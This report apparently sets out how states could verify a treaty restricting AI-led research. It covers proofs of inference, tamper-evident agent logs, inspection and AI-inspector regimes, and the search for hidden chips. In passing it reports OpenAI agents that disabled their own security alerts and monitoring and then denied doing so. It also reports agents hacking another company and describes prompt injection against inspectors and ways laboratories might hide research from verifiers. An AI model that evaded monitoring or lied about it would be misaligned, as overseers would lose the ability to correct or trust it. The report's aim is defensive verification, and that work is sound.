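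These proofs take a lot of computing. In Cankaya's example, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens. At that rate, one chip can produce about 108 proofs a day. But the laboratory only has to prove the requests that the verifier picks. If it set aside 100 of its 200,000 chips, it could produce about 11,000 proofs a day, enough to show with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of requests were violations. Cankaya estimates that a model 100 times larger would need ten times as many chips for the same result, or 0.5% of the fleet. This assumes that the computing needed for a proof keeps growing as slowly with model size as it did for much smaller models. Long agent sessions would also take more computing to prove than a prompt of 2,048 tokens.

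Zero-knowledge proofs work with whole numbers, so current systems prove a close approximation of what the chip did. No one has yet worked out how to reproduce the chip's exact rounding inside a proof. Most systems require the laboratory to reveal the model's architecture, such as its number of layers, which companies often keep secret. Programming mistakes in the proof system can also let someone "prove" a false statement without anyone noticing.

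A proof that an approved model wrote an answer doesn't show whether the answer was AI research. To show that, the laboratory would also have to prove that an agreed screening program had classified the text as permissible. The screening program would probably be a language model itself, so each check would need a second proof that also takes a lot of computation. Cankaya relies on the sealed environment for now and keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a second plan in case they improve enough.

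### What exists so far

As of June 2026, nobody had built Cankaya's full system, though parts of it existed. Engineers know how to copy and hash network traffic at high speed. Taps need a companion device that removes hidden messages from the timing and addressing of packets. According to Cankaya, the most advanced such device runs on a reprogrammable switch, which attackers could target, and nobody has made a version with its logic fixed in hardware.

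A laboratory might also keep something undeclared in memory, such as a half-trained model. To check, a verifier can fill a machine's memory with random data and then ask for random pieces of it. If the machine returns them correctly and fast enough, it has no room left for anything else. In the first test by Amodo Design, an engineering company that works on verification hardware, wiping one rack took about 24 hours, and more than 100 terabytes apparently remained unwiped. A daily wipe with this method would leave no time for customers. Most of the delay probably comes from the solid-state drives, which Cankaya estimates take hours to fill, compared with tens of minutes for a pod's working memory. Moving the drives out of the monitored racks might therefore shorten the wipe a lot.

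Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* nevertheless argues that states can verify rules on AI development. Others are more cautious about today's tools. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference. Fifteen build on technology that companies already sell, but Ansari judged none of the twenty adequate against a highly capable state running its own systems. David (in Somerville) (2026), writing as a non-expert, also says in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the tools aren't ready to deploy. On this view, a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and the tools would later allow the data centres to start up again. That seems right, and it gives governments a reason to fund the tools before they have a treaty.

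### Inference only, or training as well

People who work on these tools disagree about what to verify first. Inference-only verification would show that monitored chips do nothing except run permitted models. It could support a pause in training while chatbots and commercial agents stayed available. Training verification would show that training runs stay within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of operations, which would let some training continue. *AI 2040*, a plan by the AI Futures Project, recommends starting with inference-only verification and adding training verification later.

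Inference is technically easier to check than training, mainly because it needs so little data. To reproduce an answer, the evaluation computers need only the prompt and an approved model, which they can store in advance. Even a million-token prompt takes up only about 4 megabytes. To reproduce one step in the training of a trillion-parameter model, they would need everything that training keeps in memory, which is about 16 terabytes, or four million times as much. A verifier could therefore rule out most training by insisting that every output be reproducible from an approved model and a few megabytes of input. Training also spreads over many pods, so to check it, the verifier would have to put a boundary around the whole cluster or tap its fastest internal connections.

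In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (December 1, 2026), Lui warns against putting all or most technical and political effort into this one approach. She does not consider it useless or want researchers to abandon it, nor is she calling for them to rush into training verification, which she thinks is arguably more demanding.

Reinforcement learning gives some support to her warning. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out that a developer could produce the practice attempts on monitored chips, using perhaps 95% of its compute, and secretly adjust the model's parameters with the other 5%. Each attempt would pass re-execution because a permitted model produced it.

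The list of permitted models might still make secret reinforcement learning much less efficient, without preventing it. Reinforcement learning works best when the attempts come from the latest version of the model, but the monitored chips could run only the approved version. As the secret version improved, it would learn less and less from the old one's attempts. Nobody seems to have measured how much efficiency would be lost. If the treaty allowed frequent updates to the approved models, this protection would mostly disappear.

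An inference-only rule would stop agents from training even small models on monitored chips. That would end many of the experiments described at the start of this report, including most of Anthropic's April project on weak supervision. But agents could still write training programs, design experiments, analyse old results, test existing models and improve the software that runs them. A laboratory could save the resulting ideas and programs until the pause ended, then use them all at once. A state that feared a sudden jump in its rival's abilities might want to know how much the rival had saved, but it could not learn this by checking that only permitted models were running.

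### When a permitted model does research

In the earlier example of the agent with the bug in its training program, the laboratory used an approved model, recorded the request accurately and supplied the right settings, but falsely said the work belonged to a customer. Re-execution would reproduce the answer exactly and miss the lie. The model's identity wouldn't reveal it either, because companies use the same models for research and for sale. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) therefore groups internal coding agents, evaluations and practice attempts for reinforcement learning under "internal inference", then divides that total according to whether the work makes AI more capable, which requires a person or an automated system to examine what the work was.

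In Cankaya's design, inspection software does this inside the sealed environment. It could be a language model that reads each sampled request and decides whether it breaks a rule. One existing design limits such an inspector to four answers, "true", "false", "unsure" and "error", so that it can reveal almost nothing else about the text. The laboratory might try to influence the inspector by planting instructions in the text it reads (prompt injection), and nobody yet knows how well inspectors would resist a determined state. But the hashes don't expire, so as long as the laboratory has to keep the data, the verifier can examine old requests again with better software, which a cheater would also have to fool.

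Storing the text takes little hardware. At 1,000 tokens per request and about four bytes per token, 17 billion requests a day come to 68 terabytes, which would fit on three large hard drives. Privacy is a bigger obstacle. Some business customers have contracts under which the provider keeps no transcripts, and Dean and Larsen's logging scheme leaves those transcripts out. If a treaty made the same exception, laboratories could hide work by labeling it as exempt. Without the exception, companies would have to keep text they had promised to delete, and customers would have to trust the sealed room.

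The verifier's hardest problem is that a single request reveals little about its purpose. An instruction to speed up matrix multiplication code could come from a game studio, a bank or the team building the laboratory's next model. Some requests would obviously be AI research, such as one for a new method of training language models, but a laboratory that expected inspection could have its agents divide the work into pieces that looked ordinary. The verifier would do better to sample whole sessions and follow each one from the first instruction to the final result, including any experiments it launched. Network traffic isn't grouped by session, so the verifier would need the laboratory's own records of what its agents did to reassemble the sessions and find out who gave the first instruction.

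## Reading a laboratory's internal deployment logs

An internal deployment log is a running record of what a laboratory's models do inside the laboratory. It is the most direct evidence of automated research a verifier could get, because it contains the agents' instructions, but the inspected laboratory writes and stores it. Laboratories already keep many of the records a verifier would need to reassemble agents' sessions, because they monitor their own agents for misbehaviour. OpenAI's monitoring system covered tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months, according to IT Brief UK, a technology news site.

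### What a log has to contain

Each entry would have to identify the model that acted, preferably by a hash of its parameters, because a compulsory waiting period depends on exactly which version did the work. It would also have to record who or what set the task, such as a person, a timer or another agent. If another agent set it, the entry would also have to give that agent's session number, so that an inspector can trace the instructions back to their source. The log should list the agent's tool calls, the code changes it proposed, which of them the laboratory accepted, and every experiment it launched, with the job number from the software that assigns work to the chips.

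Logs need the most detail on human approval, because "approved" could mean that someone studied a change for an hour or barely looked at it. Chan and colleagues propose that laboratories randomly sample AI-generated work and record whether a person reviewed it, what kind of review it received, how much AI helped with the review, and what defects were found later. They warn that companies may define review differently, from a quick glance to a detailed audit. A log could partly avoid this problem by recording plain facts, such as how long the reviewer had the change open and whether they looked at the code or only at an AI's summary of it. If reviewed work is as faulty as unreviewed work, the reviews are probably achieving little, unless people review only the riskiest changes.

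A person may also rewrite half of an agent's code, so a single label for the whole change would be misleading. Chan and colleagues cite a standard that Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, proposed for labelling AI-generated code.

Agents leave far more evidence than people do, including transcripts, written reasoning and intermediate results. Chan and colleagues count this as an advantage for oversight, but a dishonest laboratory could exploit the difference by crediting an agent's idea to a person. A researcher who has an idea on the train leaves no record, so the lack of a transcript would not look suspicious. A treaty could treat every step as AI work unless the laboratory had evidence that a person did it, such as dated notes or drafts. That rule would overstate automation somewhat, and researchers would resent the paperwork.

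### How hashes expose a changed entry

A tamper-evident log is a record built so that deleting or changing an entry leaves detectable traces. The simplest kind is a hash chain, in which the hash for each entry depends on that entry and on the hash before it:

Hᵢ = hash(Hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ).

Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so suppose the rule is to multiply the previous hash by 3, add the new entry and keep the last two digits. Starting from 0, the entries 14, 27 and 35 give the hashes 14, 69 and 42. The laboratory hands the verifier the last one, 42. If it later changes the second entry from 27 to 28, the hashes become 14, 70 and 45, and the last one no longer matches the verifier's 42.

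A cheater could defeat this toy rule by also changing the third entry to 32, which brings the final hash back to 42. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody has published a practical way to find a compensating change.

To check one old entry in a chain, the verifier has to recompute every hash that came after it. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until a single hash called the root remains. For example, four entries might have the hashes 14, 27, 35 and 52. Under the same toy rule, the first pair gives 3 × 14 + 27 = 69. The second gives 3 × 35 + 52 = 157, which becomes 57 because the rule keeps only the last two digits. Combining 69 and 57 gives 3 × 69 + 57 = 264, so the root is 64.

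The verifier holds only the root. To prove that the third entry belongs to the log, the laboratory shows that entry and supplies two other numbers, 52 and 69. The verifier combines 35 with 52 to get 57, then 69 with 57 to get 64, which matches. It has learned nothing about the other three entries except hashes. (Someone might guess a very short entry and test the guess against its hash, so the laboratory would add random characters to each one.)

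The proof that an entry belongs to the log grows by one hash each time the log doubles in size. At 20 actions a session, 50 million agent sessions would produce a billion entries. A hash tree with 30 levels holds 1.07 billion, so the proof for one entry takes 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. A proof of similar size can show that today's log contains all of yesterday's, unchanged. Chrome and Safari already rely on public logs of this type to catch fraudulent website certificates.

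The laboratory can still rewrite anything it has recorded since it last handed over a root, so it should hand over roots often. One root a minute comes to 46 kilobytes a day. Cankaya raises the possibility that network taps could sign the roots of a similar structure, which would let the verifier detect whether the laboratory had dropped any of the taps' hashes before they reached the verifier.

The log also needs protection from the agents. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one agent had turned off security alerts and another had removed a monitoring connection and then denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). A safer design would let agents' computers send entries to a separate machine but not edit or delete anything there. If each agent also sent that machine a signal every few seconds, a missing signal would reveal that the logger had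 been disconnected. Chan and colleagues suggest testing a laboratory's oversight by instructing an AI system to subvert research in a controlled setting and measuring how often the oversight catches it. A verifier could ask for the same test of the logger.

### Unaltered, true and complete

A matching root hash proves that nobody has altered the log since the laboratory handed the root over. The root would still match if the laboratory had originally recorded an agent's proposal under a researcher's name, or had run some agents on machines that write no log. To catch either kind of cheating, the verifier needs other records to compare with the log, ideally ones that would be hard to falsify to match it.

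Chip-hours provide the broadest test of whether the log is complete. The laboratory in the sample declaration reported 30 million chip-hours of internal inference. If each chip generates 1,000 tokens a second, or 3.6 million an hour, the log should contain about 108 trillion tokens. If it contains only 72 trillion, those tokens account for 20 million chip-hours, and the laboratory has to explain the other 10 million. Some of the gap might have an innocent explanation, since chips often wait for work. The verifier could also get a better figure for tokens per second by re-running a sample of requests.

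The same laboratory declared 1.2 million experiments. Each should appear in both the log and the scheduling software's list of jobs. If a job is missing from the log, someone launched an experiment without recording it there. A logged experiment with no matching job suggests that someone made it up, perhaps to pad the record of human work. Hashes from network taps, the subject of *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), would add another independent record.

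Power readings can confirm that a large job ran at the time recorded in the log. With the figures used earlier, 512 chips going from idle to busy would draw about 410 extra kilowatts. That is less than 0.2% of what a site with 200,000 busy chips uses, so the main meter would not reveal it, but a meter on those racks would. The reading would be the same whether a person or an agent had started the job.

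Invoices are a useful check on the log because another company often writes them. If a laboratory rents its chips, the totals on its cloud provider's invoices should match the log's. The two companies might collude, particularly if their government told them to, but they would also have to falsify what they told investors and tax authorities. Many laboratories also track how much AI each employee uses, which is how OpenAI could report that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day. If those records showed $2,400 for a researcher and the logged sessions added up to $900, the log would be missing more than half of that researcher's AI use.

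Code repositories offer the best check on who did the work. In Git, the system most programmers use, every saved change includes the hash of the one before it, so a repository is a hash chain, and many employees hold copies. The verifier could match each accepted change to the agent session that produced it. People should have written the changes that have no session, and the verifier can check whether they plausibly could have written that much. Suppose a laboratory's log shows agents writing 20% of its code, while each engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2024, as the typical Anthropic engineer did in the second quarter of 2026. The engineers would have to be writing 6.4 times as much by hand as in 2024. It is much more likely that agents wrote most of that code without being logged.

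All these checks can miss a small lie about authorship. If a researcher copies an agent's idea into a notebook and presents it as their own, the chip-hours, power readings, bills and code will all look right, so an inspector has to read the log to find the lie.

### Tracing one change back to its origin

Inspectors would learn more about who leads the research by sampling the changes that the laboratory accepted into its training methods, and tracing each one back through the log, than by sampling log entries at random. Most entries are trivial, such as an agent opening a file, and would show little about who leads.

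The invented example below uses the laboratory from the sample declaration and follows a change to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how strongly each step adjusts the model's parameters over the course of training. The inspector starts with the acceptance of the change and works backward.

| Step, latest first | Log entry | Independent check | Who did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | A researcher approved 310 changed lines after having them open for four minutes | Repository shows the same name and time | Human |
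| Final code | One agent session with 46 tool calls | Session output matches the accepted code | AI |
| Large test | An agent launched a 40-hour run on 512 chips | Job list and rack power meter agree | AI |
| Small tests | An agent designed and ran 180 experiments, which a researcher approved with one click | Job list shows 180 jobs | AI, with human approval |
| Idea | Another agent proposed the new schedule after reading about a failed run | No earlier mention in the log | AI |
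| Task | A researcher asked for ways to make late training more stable | Message system holds the request | Human |

The agents completed most of the work from a general request, and a person approved the result, so the work would count as level 4 on Epoch AI's scale. It would be legal under a ban on fully autonomous research but would count towards any cap on AI-led research.

The laboratory declared that a person must approve every experiment, but here a person approved 180 of them with a single click. Whether that breaks the rule depends on how the treaty defines approval, but the inspector now has a name, a time and a list of job numbers to ask about.

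An inspector also has to know how far back to trace the choice of a problem. The researcher may have asked about late training because an agent's weekly report had recommended it, and a person may have requested that report. The inspector would conclude that a human chose the problem if the trace ended at the researcher's request, but that an AI did if it ended at the report. The parties would need to agree on a stopping point, such as the first human-written instruction the inspector reaches, and apply it to every trace, even though it would sometimes credit people with an agent's suggestion.

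Searching the whole log can help reveal when a laboratory gives people too much credit. If a researcher claims to have thought of a new schedule on Tuesday, but an agent described the same schedule in a session on Monday, the laboratory should explain the overlap. The researcher might never have seen that session, since researchers often have the same idea independently, but repeated overlaps would be hard to attribute to coincidence.

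The number of traces an inspector needs depends on the treaty. One clear violation is enough to show that a laboratory broke a ban. Measuring the share of research that AI leads takes many more, because the margin of error at 95% confidence is roughly

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the share found in the sample and n is the number of traces. If AI led 26 of 100 sampled changes, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 35%, so the inspector could not tell whether the laboratory had crossed a limit of 25%. With 1,000 traces the margin shrinks to about 2.7 percentage points. A team that completed four traces a day would need 25 working days for the first sample and about a year for the second. Anthropic's share rose from under 1% to 26% in half that time.

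### How people could read the log

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists both kinds of inspection among its methods: audits led by people, which require some access and trust, and audit trails that are difficult to falsify. The inspected party will worry most about the human auditors, because a log full of research instructions is close to a complete account of how to build its next model.

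States could station resident inspectors at each laboratory. Residents could notice a sudden change within days, which no visiting team could do. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union each kept up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's missile plants for 13 years. Those inspectors watched the gates and checked what came out. The important evidence in an AI laboratory is inside, so residents there would learn about new methods as researchers developed them. Cankaya suggests that the inspected party could require teams of people with diverse backgrounds who watch one another, which might make spying harder. Even if guards searched inspectors' bags for drives, the inspectors would still remember what they had learned.

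A reading room gives visitors access to the records for a limited time, on the laboratory's own machines. Companies already give outside evaluators similar access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for a total of six days to examine how agents had hacked another company, Hugging Face. The report states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted. METR's review of Anthropic's data in October ended with heavier redactions. In both cases, the company had invited the reviewers and could expect them to keep its secrets.

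Readers in such a room also need to know that the records are real. A centre in Banbury began examining Huawei's source code for the British government in 2010, but in 2018 its oversight board reported that the centre still could not be sure this was the code running in British networks. Merkle proofs would largely solve that problem for logs, because readers could use less than a kilobyte of hashes to check that the page on the screen belongs to the record the laboratory committed to months earlier.

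The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a compromise called managed access, in which inspectors work under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. Any member state can demand a challenge inspection of a site in another. The inspected state may then remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict chemical analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. It may also limit inspectors to a few rooms, which they choose at random. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden does not violate the treaty.

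A laboratory could treat its logs in much the same way. In the example above, it might black out the numbers in the learning-rate schedule and the name of an unreleased model, and let the inspectors choose five traces out of 100 to read in more detail. If it had hashed each field of an entry separately, it could reveal who approved a change while hiding the code, and still prove that the name came from the original entry. The inspectors could still see most of what the treaty requires, including who set the task, which agent did the work and when a person approved it.

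Managed access works less well for establishing where an idea came from. To decide whether a change came from an agent's proposal, someone has to compare the two, and the laboratory wants to hide both. States also have little experience of managed access in real disputes. No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention demanded a challenge inspection in its first 25 years, so inspectors had practised the procedure only in exercises.

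### AI inspectors

A machine could make that comparison and report only the result. Arms control researchers have built simpler devices for the same purpose. Cankaya describes CIVET, a system that runs software that both sides developed on simple hardware. It analyses radiation readings from nuclear warheads and shows inspectors only whether the warhead passed.

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) applies this idea to private files such as source code. The files' owner first hands over a hash of every file, so the owner cannot change a file during the inspection without detection. A language model then runs inside a protected area of a processor, where it can list, search and read the files. An outside verifier asks the model questions and receives only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Every request the model makes and every file it receives goes into a hash chain, which the model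 and the owner both sign. A full account of the model's reasoning goes into an encrypted report that only the owner can open.

Restricting the answers also limits how much a dishonest verifier can steal. Each answer is one of four options and carries at most two bits, so a session of 40 questions can reveal at most 80 bits. That is too little to copy a 256-bit secret key, let alone a model. Even daily sessions over a 90-day quarter would reveal at most 900 bytes, about a paragraph of text.

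The number of bits disclosed is a poor measure of their value, however. A rival would benefit greatly from knowing whether a laboratory had abandoned a particular method, even though the answer is only one bit. The parties would therefore have to agree on the questions as well as their number, and limit them to authorship and approval. For example, they might ask whether any agent described a particular change before the researcher who claims credit for it.

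Rowstron tested the system on the published code of 21 computer science papers. Its AI inspector had to judge whether the code implemented what the paper described and whether there was good evidence that the code had produced the paper's results. When Rowstron paired the code with a randomly chosen paper that didn't match it, the inspector answered no to both questions every time. With the matching papers, five answers were unexpected, but Rowstron checked them by hand and thought the inspector seemed to be correct. The inspector also flagged that Rowstron's own draft described limits on questioning that the program did not yet contain. An inspector comparing a laboratory's permission list with its actual practice would look for a similar mismatch.

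The system was less consistent on matters of judgement. Three other questions asked whether the code was complete and tested, how good it was, and whether its cryptography was correct. Swapping the paper should not have affected the answers, because the code stayed the same, but 18 of the 63 changed. Rowstron thinks most of these were borderline cases. Many questions about research automation would be borderline too, such as whether a person "directed" an agent or merely agreed with it, so a treaty should rely on questions of fact wherever possible.

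Rowstron's prototype would also need changes before rival states could use it. It sent the text it read to Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and it simulated the protected processor instead of using a real one. A laboratory would be very unlikely to send its research logs to a competitor, but a smaller model running entirely inside the protected area would judge them less well. The verifier would also have to trust the company that made the processor. It would be better to run an AI inspector in the sealed evaluation rooms described earlier, which have separate computers for each side.

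Prompt injection is harder to fix. Rowstron does not think it feasible to keep planted instructions out of the files, since the inspector has to read those files to do its job. The laboratory would have had to plant the instructions before the inspection, and the signed chain would preserve the evidence. Rowstron expects courts or contracts to deal with the culprit afterwards. Rival states may have no such court, though a verifier could present the evidence to other governments. An agent might also write such instructions into the log on its own, so their presence would not prove that the laboratory meant to cheat.

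Monitoring inside companies suggests that AI can at least handle the volume of logs. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, along with others they might have missed. It raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in five months, many of them from deliberate tests. Unlike OpenAI, however, a state that was breaking a treaty would want the monitoring to fail.

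It would probably be best to have an AI inspector classify thousands of traces and let people read a few dozen of them, chosen at random, under managed access. If the people classified one trace in ten differently from the AI, both governments would know roughly how far to trust the rest of its classifications. A suspicious trace could then be disclosed in stages, starting with only the verdict, then the names and times, and the full text only as a last resort. Cankaya wants the parties to agree on such stages in advance and ensure they end in a finding of either technical error or malice, because otherwise a cheater can dismiss every anomaly as a malfunction.

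### South Africa's production records

Inspectors have previously reconstructed a secret programme's history from its records. South Africa built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them, and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. It then had to declare all its nuclear material, and the IAEA's member states asked the agency to verify that the declaration was complete. According to the IAEA's 1992 report, a team of senior safeguards staff met South African officials five times between December 1991 and August 1992, and also asked for historical operating and accounting records.

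The normal method of comparing what went into a plant with what came out did not work. Enrichment produces a little useful material and a lot of waste, and most of the uranium-235, the isotope that weapons need, had ended up in the waste. The operators attached no value to the waste and had hauled it away, a participant in the work explains in *Estimating HEU Production in South Africa*, a transcript from PNNL, an American government laboratory. But they had kept detailed records of 15 years of operation, which the inspectors used to reconstruct how the plant had run, estimate its losses and work out how much weapons-grade uranium it could have made. By September 1993 the IAEA had concluded that this amount was consistent with the declaration, according to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, though work on the low-enriched uranium continued.

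The audit was possible partly because the South Africans had retained such records, which the participant in the PNNL transcript calls "extremely fortunate". The government destroyed an estimated 12,000 other documents about the weapons programme, according to South African History Online. A treaty on automated research should therefore require laboratories to keep their logs for a fixed number of years. Storage would cost little, since the quarter's 108 trillion tokens in the earlier example would fit on about 18 large hard drives.

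South Africa's records were also more convincing because the operators had written them to run a plant, years before anyone expected an inspection. Once a treaty is in force, laboratories will know that a rival may read their logs, and will write them with that in mind. The logs they are keeping now are better evidence of how they work when nobody is checking. A laboratory could compute a 32-byte Merkle root of its existing logs today and deposit it with a neutral body without revealing anything about its research. If its government signed a treaty in 2028, inspectors could ask to see entries from 2026 and check them against the root to confirm that nobody had changed them since the deposit.

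## Looking for compute that was never declared

A laboratory's logs cover only the machines it has declared. Research agents could also run on covert compute (AI chips the inspected party has not declared), and inspectors would not know which logs or meters to ask for. The verifier has to find these chips without the owner's help.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the control of AI hardware into three jobs: watching the chips at monitored sites, making sure new chips go to those sites, and finding existing chips elsewhere. They reviewed eight proposals for controlling AI internationally and found that most attention went to the first job. They expect the search for hidden chips to be the first of the three to fail as the compute needed for a violation shrinks.

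### Following chips from the factory

Chips are easiest to count at the factory. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, produces almost all of the most advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only one, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at these plants could register each chip and follow it through testing and packaging to a declared data centre. If that worked, no new chips would reach hidden sites, and the verifier would only have to find chips that already existed when the treaty began.

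For existing chips, the verifier would start from sales records and subtract the chips that were declared or are known to be scrapped from the total produced. Nuclear inspectors do the same subtraction. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had used public data to trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips, or 78%, to the company that owns them. They think investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, which would leave roughly a million.

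Knowing who owns the chips doesn't tell the verifier where they are. Epoch AI also maps large data centres from satellite images and permits. In November 2025 its map covered about 15% of the AI compute that manufacturers had delivered, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Governments that could demand customer records should be able to locate a much larger share.

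Smuggling makes sales records less reliable, because the named buyer may not have the chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s into China in breach of American export controls, about a third of China's total. The 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mostly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI's median guess is that investigators and journalists have detected a quarter of it.

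Comparing a company's chip imports with an inventory of its sites can reveal a gap. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference gives investigators a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't show where the chips went. In Epoch AI's model, it is possible that none of them reached China.

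*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests searching customs data for imports far above what a region's declared data centres need, and having banks flag large purchases of AI hardware. Neither method would catch chips made domestically, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as TSMC's. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the policy institute IAPS, proposes that chips prove their location cryptographically. A hidden chip could stay offline, but the verifier would still know which chip had stopped reporting and who had bought it.

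### Heat, cooling and electricity

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so cooling equipment is often the best clue in overhead images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts but fits into about 2,000 square metres. It needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 fit into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

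In the best public test, an image classifier built by Joshua Clymer found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their threshold rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Thermal images could add evidence that a building is in use. Satellite Vu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, a vendor's account, advertises 3.5-metre-resolution images that show when a data centre starts running.

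Electricity records could also help reveal undeclared data centres. Scher and Thiergart put the draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, and a data centre's demand stays nearly flat day and night. But cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories have flat demand too. One estimate counts 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough to examine one by one, but there are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A state could also generate its own power, which would leave no utility contract to find.

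All these thresholds apply only if nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a state disguised its sites or spread its chips among many ordinary buildings, a verifier could not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger ones would be hard to hide.

### Inspecting a suspect site

The verifier needs a right to enter a building to learn what is inside it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests international search warrants, perhaps approved by a judge appointed with the host country's consent, and short-notice inspections like those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Baker and colleagues suggest that the treaty could count a host's refusal as a violation in itself.

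Random inspections would achieve little. If 30 of 10,000 candidate buildings contained hidden chips, 100 random inspections would have a 26% chance of finding any. Inspectors would therefore depend on leads, such as intercepted messages, payments for rented chips, unusual hiring or a tip from an insider. Arms control treaties from SALT I to New START allowed each side to monitor the other with its own satellites and similar means, and forbade interference with them. A treaty on AI could include the same clause. Governments might still hesitate to request an inspection if doing so would reveal how they knew where to look.

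### Where the 98.5% estimate comes from

In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which its creators call a recommendation and not a prediction, the United States and China locate nearly all existing chips and move them to data centres that both can audit. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the plan, gives the project's estimate that the two countries could find 98.5% of the chips. The argument is that most chips sit in data centres too large to hide, and that customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to the rest.

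The project's team estimates that if China began a competent diversion effort a year before the deal, it could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This is an 80% interval, so the 98.5% figure seems to come from its cautious end, and the team sees about a one-in-ten chance that China could hide more. The estimate also assumes that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently. Members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and still describe their uncertainty as substantial.

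Alexander applies 98.5% to China's own chips, while the team's range refers to the world's compute, which makes a large difference. Epoch AI's figures imply that at the end of 2025 China had about 2 million H100-equivalents and the world about 22 million. At those totals, 1.5% of China's compute is 30,000 H100-equivalents, but 1.4% of the world's is about 300,000, or 15% of China's total.

Public data cannot support either figure yet. The 90% range for smuggled chips alone is 1.3 million wide, more than forty times the 30,000 that the verifier would be trying to rule out. If China declared 1.7 million H100-equivalents, the declaration could be complete or could omit several hundred thousand. The 98.5% figure is an untested forecast of what two governments might achieve with full access to suppliers' records.

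### What the missing chips could do

As an illustration, if each of the 30,000 hidden H100-equivalents (1.5% of China's estimated total) generated 1,000 tokens a second, the rate used earlier for a laboratory's chips, together they would produce 30 million tokens a second, or 2.6 trillion a day. If one research agent generates 50 tokens a second without a break, the chips could run 600,000 agents at once. By comparison, Scher thinks the number of people whose skills matter to frontier AI is plausibly in the thousands or tens of thousands.

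The token rate is the weakest assumption. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that 100,000 of Nvidia's later H200 chips could serve over 800 million users a month. At 1,000 tokens a second per chip, each user would get about 10,800 tokens a day, which is plausible for a chatbot. A large model working through long tasks might generate only 100 tokens a second per chip, which would reduce the 600,000 agents to 60,000.

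Experiments reduce the number of agents that the hidden chips could support much further. Assuming a price of $2 per chip-hour, Anthropic's April project on weak supervision used about 9,000 chip-hours, or about 11 for every hour an agent worked. If the hidden agents needed chips at the same rate, 30,000 chips could support about 2,700 agents, less than half a percent of the first figure. Those agents could still complete 80 projects of that size every day.

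The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of hidden compute and shows how long each would take to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Agents, if they run no experiments | Agents, with experiments | Projects like Anthropic's | Time for a run of 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 6 million | 27,000 | 800 a day | 10 days |
| 30,000 | 600,000 | 2,700 | 80 a day | 3 months |
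| 1,000 | 20,000 | 90 | 19 a week | 8 years |
| 100 | 2,000 | 9 | 2 a week | 79 years |

### Small clusters and research rules

If a treaty limited only giant training runs, verifiers could ignore a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips, because such a run would take eight years on it and be obsolete before it finished. Baker and colleagues therefore restrict their study of verification to uses of thousands of chips over several months. But if a treaty banned AI-led research, a state could use the 1,000-chip cluster to violate it on the cluster's first day of operation. The cluster would draw a little over a megawatt, well below the size at which satellite images reliably reveal data centers.

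Useful research can need even less compute. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading openly available models of 2024. About half came from work that used less than eight H100-equivalents, roughly a single server. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

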